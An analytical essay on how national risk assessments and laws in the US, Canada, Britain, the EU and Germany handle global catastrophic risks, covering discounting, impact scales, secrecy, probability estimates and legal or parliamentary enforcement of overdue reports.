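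The Canadian Act covers the effects of foreign wars, a global danger that other laws often miss. In the case of war, ministers' plans must include measures to "mitigate the effects of foreign armed conflict on Canada", so a minister would find it hard to argue that a nuclear war between two distant countries was outside the Act.

Very few of the laws set a period. The American climate law, found in the U.S. Code's *Scientific assessment*, sets the longest. It requires an analysis of how global change affects matters such as agriculture, water and health, and projections of the major trends. Elsewhere, officials usually choose the period, scale and method themselves.

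### How national risk assessments treat extreme risks

Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk* (published in *Risk Analysis* in March 2023), examined how much such choices affect the outcome. They invented six risks with different probabilities and death tolls, then ranked them while varying the scenario (a challenging case or the worst case), the period (one year or 50), the discount rate (zero or 3 percent a year) and the decision rule. According to their summary, the order of the risks changed in seven of the eight analyses.

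A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose one hazard causes an average of 1,000 deaths every year. Another causes an average of 45 deaths in the first year, and that average rises by 45 each year, reaching 2,250 in the fiftieth. At a 3 percent discount rate, a death in the fiftieth year counts about 23 percent as much as a death today.

| Assumption | Steady hazard | Growing hazard |
|---|---|---|
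| First year only | 1,000 | 45 |
| 50 years, no discount | 50,000 | About 57,400 |
| 50 years, 3 percent discount | About 25,700 | About 22,600 |

The steady hazard looks 22 times worse than the growing one over one year. The growing hazard is worse over 50 years, but discounting reverses the order again. All three comparisons use the same estimates of the hazards. If both hazards were steady, discounting would reduce their totals by the same proportion and leave their order unchanged. Discounting therefore gives less relative weight to hazards that are expected to grow, which according to RAND include nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

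The top of the impact scale also matters. Kevin Kohler's *National risk assessments of cross-border risks*, published by the Center for Security Studies in Zurich, compares the assessments of nine European countries and the insurer Swiss Re. Boyd and Wilson relay his finding that COVID-19 was worse than the most severe pandemic scenario in most national assessments, even though it killed fewer than 0.6 percent of the people it infected. Only Switzerland and the Netherlands had a top impact category that roughly matched it, and neither scale could have distinguished COVID-19 from something worse.

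On the German scale, a disaster that killed 20,000 people would get the same score for deaths as the fictional Modi-SARS pandemic, which killed at least 375 times as many. If the two were equally likely, they would fall in the same square of a risk matrix, the grid that many governments use to plot likelihood against impact. Boyd and Wilson found a milder version of this problem in a set of risks they invented, where two risks were close together near the top of the grid even though one had 20 times the expected deaths of the other.

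Boyd and Wilson also looked for global catastrophes in five national assessments and found few, if any. Norway's assessment has one sentence noting that a large eruption could cool the Earth by several degrees, but nothing on what this would do to the world. Boyd and Wilson argue that such omissions are a mistake even by ordinary standards, because they estimate that several existential risks have a higher average death toll than all the other risks that governments commonly assess. The comparison covers a single year and counts only people alive today, so it doesn't depend on special concern for future generations.

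Boyd and Wilson's argument depends heavily on the probabilities. If an analyst cuts the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, its expected toll falls by 99 percent and it may rank much lower. They accept that the figures are very uncertain, but reply that a government can debate whether a risk deserves priority only if the assessment includes it. That is a good reason to include the risk, but not to trust its rank.

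The periods are short and some risks are missing because many national assessments help emergency services decide what to rehearse and buy, and those services can do little about risks such as an asteroid impact. Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, drew on twelve interviews with British civil servants and reported that the national assessment did not sufficiently explore risks that are unlikely or whose likelihood is hard to estimate. A separate assessment with a longer period would be most useful for these risks.

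The European Commission already recommends, according to Kohler, that national assessments include any risk, however rare, whose impact could exceed 0.6 percent of national income, and that they look at least 25 to 35 years ahead. Countries don't have to follow this advice. The Commission found that only a few countries, including Belgium, mentioned a time horizon in the 2023 round, and that roughly 60 percent of the reporting countries fully complied with its reporting guidelines.

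#### Secrecy

Boyd and Wilson complain that most national assessments involve little public consultation and that some are explicitly secret. Even local authorities are often unaware of the registers meant for them. Boyd and Wilson propose an online tool that would let experts and the public change the assumptions and see how the ranking shifts.

Governments have good reason to keep some scenarios secret, but that doesn't justify hiding how they assess risks. A government can reveal how many years it looks ahead, where its impact scale stops and why it excluded a natural hazard without helping an attacker.

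Britain's experience suggests that governments can also publish more of the content of their risk assessments. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, notes in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* that the register contained 89 risks, up from 38 in the 2020 edition. Many of them had previously appeared only in the confidential assessment, so officials had evidently withheld a good deal that they later judged safe to release.

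#### Weak probability estimates

The other common reply is that nobody knows the probabilities well enough to publish them. Kohler's comparison partly supports this. In 2015 the Swiss assessment put the annual chance of a certain severe solar storm at 1 in 80, and in 2020 at 1 in 1,700. The estimated chance over 30 years therefore fell from about 31 percent to less than 2 percent. Officials had adopted a new mathematical analysis, but later evidence from tree rings suggests that large storms may be more common than scientists had thought.

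National estimates differ even more for volcanoes. Switzerland put the chance of an eruption affecting the country at 1 in 70,000, while British officials put their own volcanic risk between 1 in 20 and 1 in 4. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the two countries are at different distances from Iceland and may have assessed different eruptions. More seriously, neither assessment mentioned a Tambora-scale eruption elsewhere in the world, which Boyd and Wilson gave a probability of 1 in 625 a year, or about 4.7 percent over 30 years.

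The evidence on human extinction is even thinner. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* calls estimates of its likelihood speculative, because extinction would be unprecedented and could result from interactions between social, environmental and economic systems that are hard to model. *Assessing and Addressing US Health Security Risks* recommends a national risk assessment for the United States but warns against basing decisions on the assessment's conclusions alone.

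Specialists in expert judgement hold that risks can be quantified even when data are poor. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, which concerns melting ice sheets and rising seas, points out that analysts of nuclear accidents and earthquakes have worked with insufficient data and untested models for more than 50 years. These analysts treat a probability as a measure of an expert's uncertainty, not an estimate of a hidden "true" distribution. They can test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. The paper dismisses appeals to "deep uncertainty" as a way to disguise unstructured guesswork.

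This is a strong reply to RAND's refusal to give a total, at least for physical hazards. An expert who judges past ice loss well probably has some skill at judging future ice loss. It is less clear how to test who can judge the risk of nuclear war or AI takeover well, since success at forecasting elections or chip prices may not carry over. A government could still publish such estimates if it marked them as untested opinion. It should also publish the reasoning, as the Swiss figures show, because outside scientists can only challenge an analysis they can see.

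### Suing over an overdue American report

Under the U.S. Administrative Procedure Act, which governs lawsuits against federal agencies, a court "shall" compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The Supreme Court explained the limits of this remedy in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004).

The case concerned federal land in Utah that Congress might later protect as wilderness. The Secretary of the Interior had to manage the land so that it remained suitable for protection, and environmental groups argued that off-road vehicles were damaging it. The Court unanimously ruled against them, holding that a plaintiff must identify a discrete action that the law requires the agency to take. The duty to keep the land suitable was mandatory, but it left officials to decide how. A judge who enforced such a broad duty would end up supervising the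 agency's daily work.

The Court contrasted this with a duty to act by a certain date. Congress had given the communications regulator six months to issue rules for connecting telephone networks. If the regulator had missed the deadline, a judge could have ordered it to issue the rules promptly but could not have dictated their content.

For the report required by the 2022 Act, the U.S. Code specifies the official, the document and the date. A judge could therefore order the Secretary of Homeland Security to submit the first report within, say, six months, but could not decide that the risk from AI is 5 percent and order the Secretary to report that figure.

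Missing sections are a harder case. Each report "shall include" nine matters, and a plaintiff could plausibly argue that the estimate of total risk and the comprehensive list are discrete requirements. A report with no list would be easy to fault. If the list had 20 entries and the plaintiff wanted 25, the dispute would be about quality, and the department would probably win.

The emergency annex has no deadline, but the department must still produce it, so a plaintiff could claim unreasonable delay. The claim would become easier to argue each year, but the judge would have to decide how long such a plan should take. The duty to "regularly consult" experts resembles the broad mandate in *Norton* and would be much harder to enforce.

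The final negotiators accidentally made a lawsuit easier when they moved the duty from the President to the Secretary. The Supreme Court has held since 1992 that the President is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the Act would largely not have applied to the report under the earlier drafts.

#### Whether a court would hear the case

The department could respond that a report to Congress is for Congress to judge. Government lawyers would cite the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Hodel* (1988), in which environmental groups and several states challenged the Interior Secretary over offshore oil leasing. One complaint was that he had not properly explained to Congress why he had rejected its members' proposals. The court declined to judge the explanation, reasoning that Congress was better placed to decide whether it was satisfied and had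 its own ways to respond.

That reasoning is convincing when the dispute is about a report's quality, but much less so when no report exists. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Brennan*, a federal judge in California ordered the government to produce an overdue climate assessment. Her decision doesn't bind other judges. *Hodel* carries particular weight in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit's rulings bind the trial court, so a plaintiff based elsewhere would be wise to sue in their home district.

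The plaintiff must also have suffered a concrete injury. The Interior Department disputed this in *Trustees for Alaska v. Hodel* (1986), a Ninth Circuit case about a report to Congress on oil drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. It argued that the report could harm the plaintiffs only if Congress later allowed drilling, which was speculative. The court nevertheless ruled for the plaintiffs and required the department to seek public comment before submitting the report.

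Those plaintiffs had two advantages. Their members used the land in question, and a separate environmental law gave the public a right to comment. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Lujan* (1991), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts that the Interior Secretary first intended to send the report alone, then added an environmental impact statement and tried to submit the statement without circulating it. Nobody has a comparable right to comment on the assessment of global catastrophic risk, and everyone on Earth is equally exposed to an asteroid.

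The best plaintiff might be a state emergency agency that can show it needed the federal findings for its own plans. A research group could argue that the delay deprived it of information, because the report would have been published online under the general publication law. The department would answer that the 2022 Act requires the report to go to four committees, not to the public, and it is hard to predict who would win.

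A successful plaintiff might also gain very little. In *National Wildlife Federation v. United States*, the law required an explanation of shortfalls in the Forest Service's budget for fiscal 1979. The budget didn't explain them adequately, but officials later gave the information in testimony to congressional committees. Judge Gesell ruled that the testimony made the issue moot, even though the plaintiffs argued that the President himself had to prepare the explanation.

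Homeland Security could try the same defence if it had briefed the committees on the RAND study. The defence should fail, because the plaintiffs in the forestry case had conceded that the testimony covered everything required, whereas the RAND study has no total estimate or comprehensive list. But the Secretary could end much of the dispute by sending the committees the study with a short covering letter and a few extra pages. A sensible plaintiff would therefore start with a freedom of information request for whatever the department has already submitted, which costs far less than a lawsuit and might make one unnecessary.

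### Britain, the European Union and Germany

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 has its own enforcement clause. Section 10 allows a minister, or any responder listed in the Act, to take another responder to the High Court, or to the Court of Session in Scotland, for failing to perform duties that include assessing risks. The court can make any order it thinks appropriate. A minister can also demand information from a responder about what it has done, and would normally do this before going to court.

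Members of the public aren't on the list in section 10. A resident who thought a council had neglected its risk assessment would have to apply for ordinary judicial review, and the case would be difficult to make because the council need only assess risks "from time to time".

Section 10 mainly lets central government enforce the duties of local bodies. For example, a minister can sue a county council that has ignored the risk of flooding. Central government knows the most about global catastrophic risks such as nuclear war, but nobody can sue ministers for failing to assess them, because the Act gives ministers no duty to assess national risks.

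The European Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a member state that breaks EU law. It first sends a formal notice, then a reasoned opinion that sets a deadline for compliance, and finally takes the case to the Court of Justice. If the state ignores the Court's judgment, the Commission can ask the Court to impose a financial penalty. Few of the other duties in the tables carry such a strong sanction.

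The Commission's power to take member states to the Court of Justice would be difficult to use against poor risk reports. The five countries that sent nothing in the 2023 round are all outside the EU, so the Commission can't sue them. It extended the deadline itself, so it would look foolish suing a member state for lateness. It could more easily sue a state that sent a link instead of a summary, but it would probably just get a proper summary of the same narrow assessment. Nothing in Article 6 would let the Court order a government to study supereruptions.

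The critical entities directive is a clearer case, because Germany and other member states missed its deadline for a national assessment. Even there, the Commission decides whether to begin proceedings, and citizens can't force it to. The Commission may reasonably prefer to help a late government finish its assessment.

The Commission has duties too, including one to update its overview of disaster risks "regularly". If it never did so, the European Parliament or a member state could call on it to act and, if it still did nothing, take it to the Court of Justice. The judges would have little basis for a ruling, because "regularly" sets no deadline.

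**Germany.** Under Section 18, the report goes to the Bundestag, and German administrative courts generally hear cases only from people who claim that the state has infringed their own rights. A citizen worried about pandemics would therefore struggle to bring a case, which leaves enforcement largely to parliament.

The minority has the most reason to use parliament's powers, because the governing parties seldom want to embarrass their own ministers. A parliamentary group can put formal written questions to the government, as the Left party did about the 2012 pandemic analysis. If the government refuses without good reason to answer, the group can go to the Federal Constitutional Court. A quarter of members can also force the Bundestag to set up a committee of inquiry, which can call witnesses and obtain files.

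These powers are considerable, but they produce information about the risk analysis rather than improving it. The Left party asked its questions only after COVID-19 had arrived, although opposition members already had the legal power in 2014 to ask what the health ministry had done about the predicted shortage of hospital beds.

### What auditors and committees can do

Auditors can judge the quality of a report, which courts try to avoid doing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could compare the Homeland Security report with the nine matters in the 2022 Act and identify any that were missing or poorly covered. It could also ask the sixteen sets of officials named in the Act whether anyone had consulted them. The department's inspector general could do much the same. Neither can order the Secretary to rewrite the report, but a critical audit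 gives legislators specific questions to ask.

Britain's National Audit Office can examine preparations for emergencies even though ministers have no statutory duty to assess them. Audit is therefore useful where a government relies on policy rather than statute, because the auditor can compare what officials promised with what they did. But an auditor, like the government's own review panels, could overlook a badly chosen scenario unless it hired people who know the hazard.

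Governments also review each other. In 2014 the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries, adopted a recommendation on managing critical risks, and has since assessed how well countries follow it. Its first assessment, in 2018, found that countries performed well on three of the recommendation's five themes but had gaps in protecting infrastructure and learning from past crises. A minister may dislike appearing near the bottom of such a comparison, but the country faces no penalty for staying there.

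Congressional committees have much stronger tools. They can question the Secretary at a public hearing, subpoena the assessment, or persuade their colleagues to withhold part of the department's budget until it arrives. Senators can also delay the confirmation of the department's nominees. Most of this would be excessive for one late report. The chair of any of the four committees could start by asking the department in writing whether it had submitted the assessment and publishing the reply.

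But someone on the committee has to remember that the report is due, and missing reports are common. In 2009 the Congressional Research Service noted that agencies had not met a separate duty to report to Congress on more than 1,000 federal rules. The two senators most likely to ask about the catastrophic-risk assessment were its sponsors, Portman and Peters. Portman left the Senate in January 2023, almost a year before the first report was due. Peters did not seek re-election in 2026 and leaves in January 2027.
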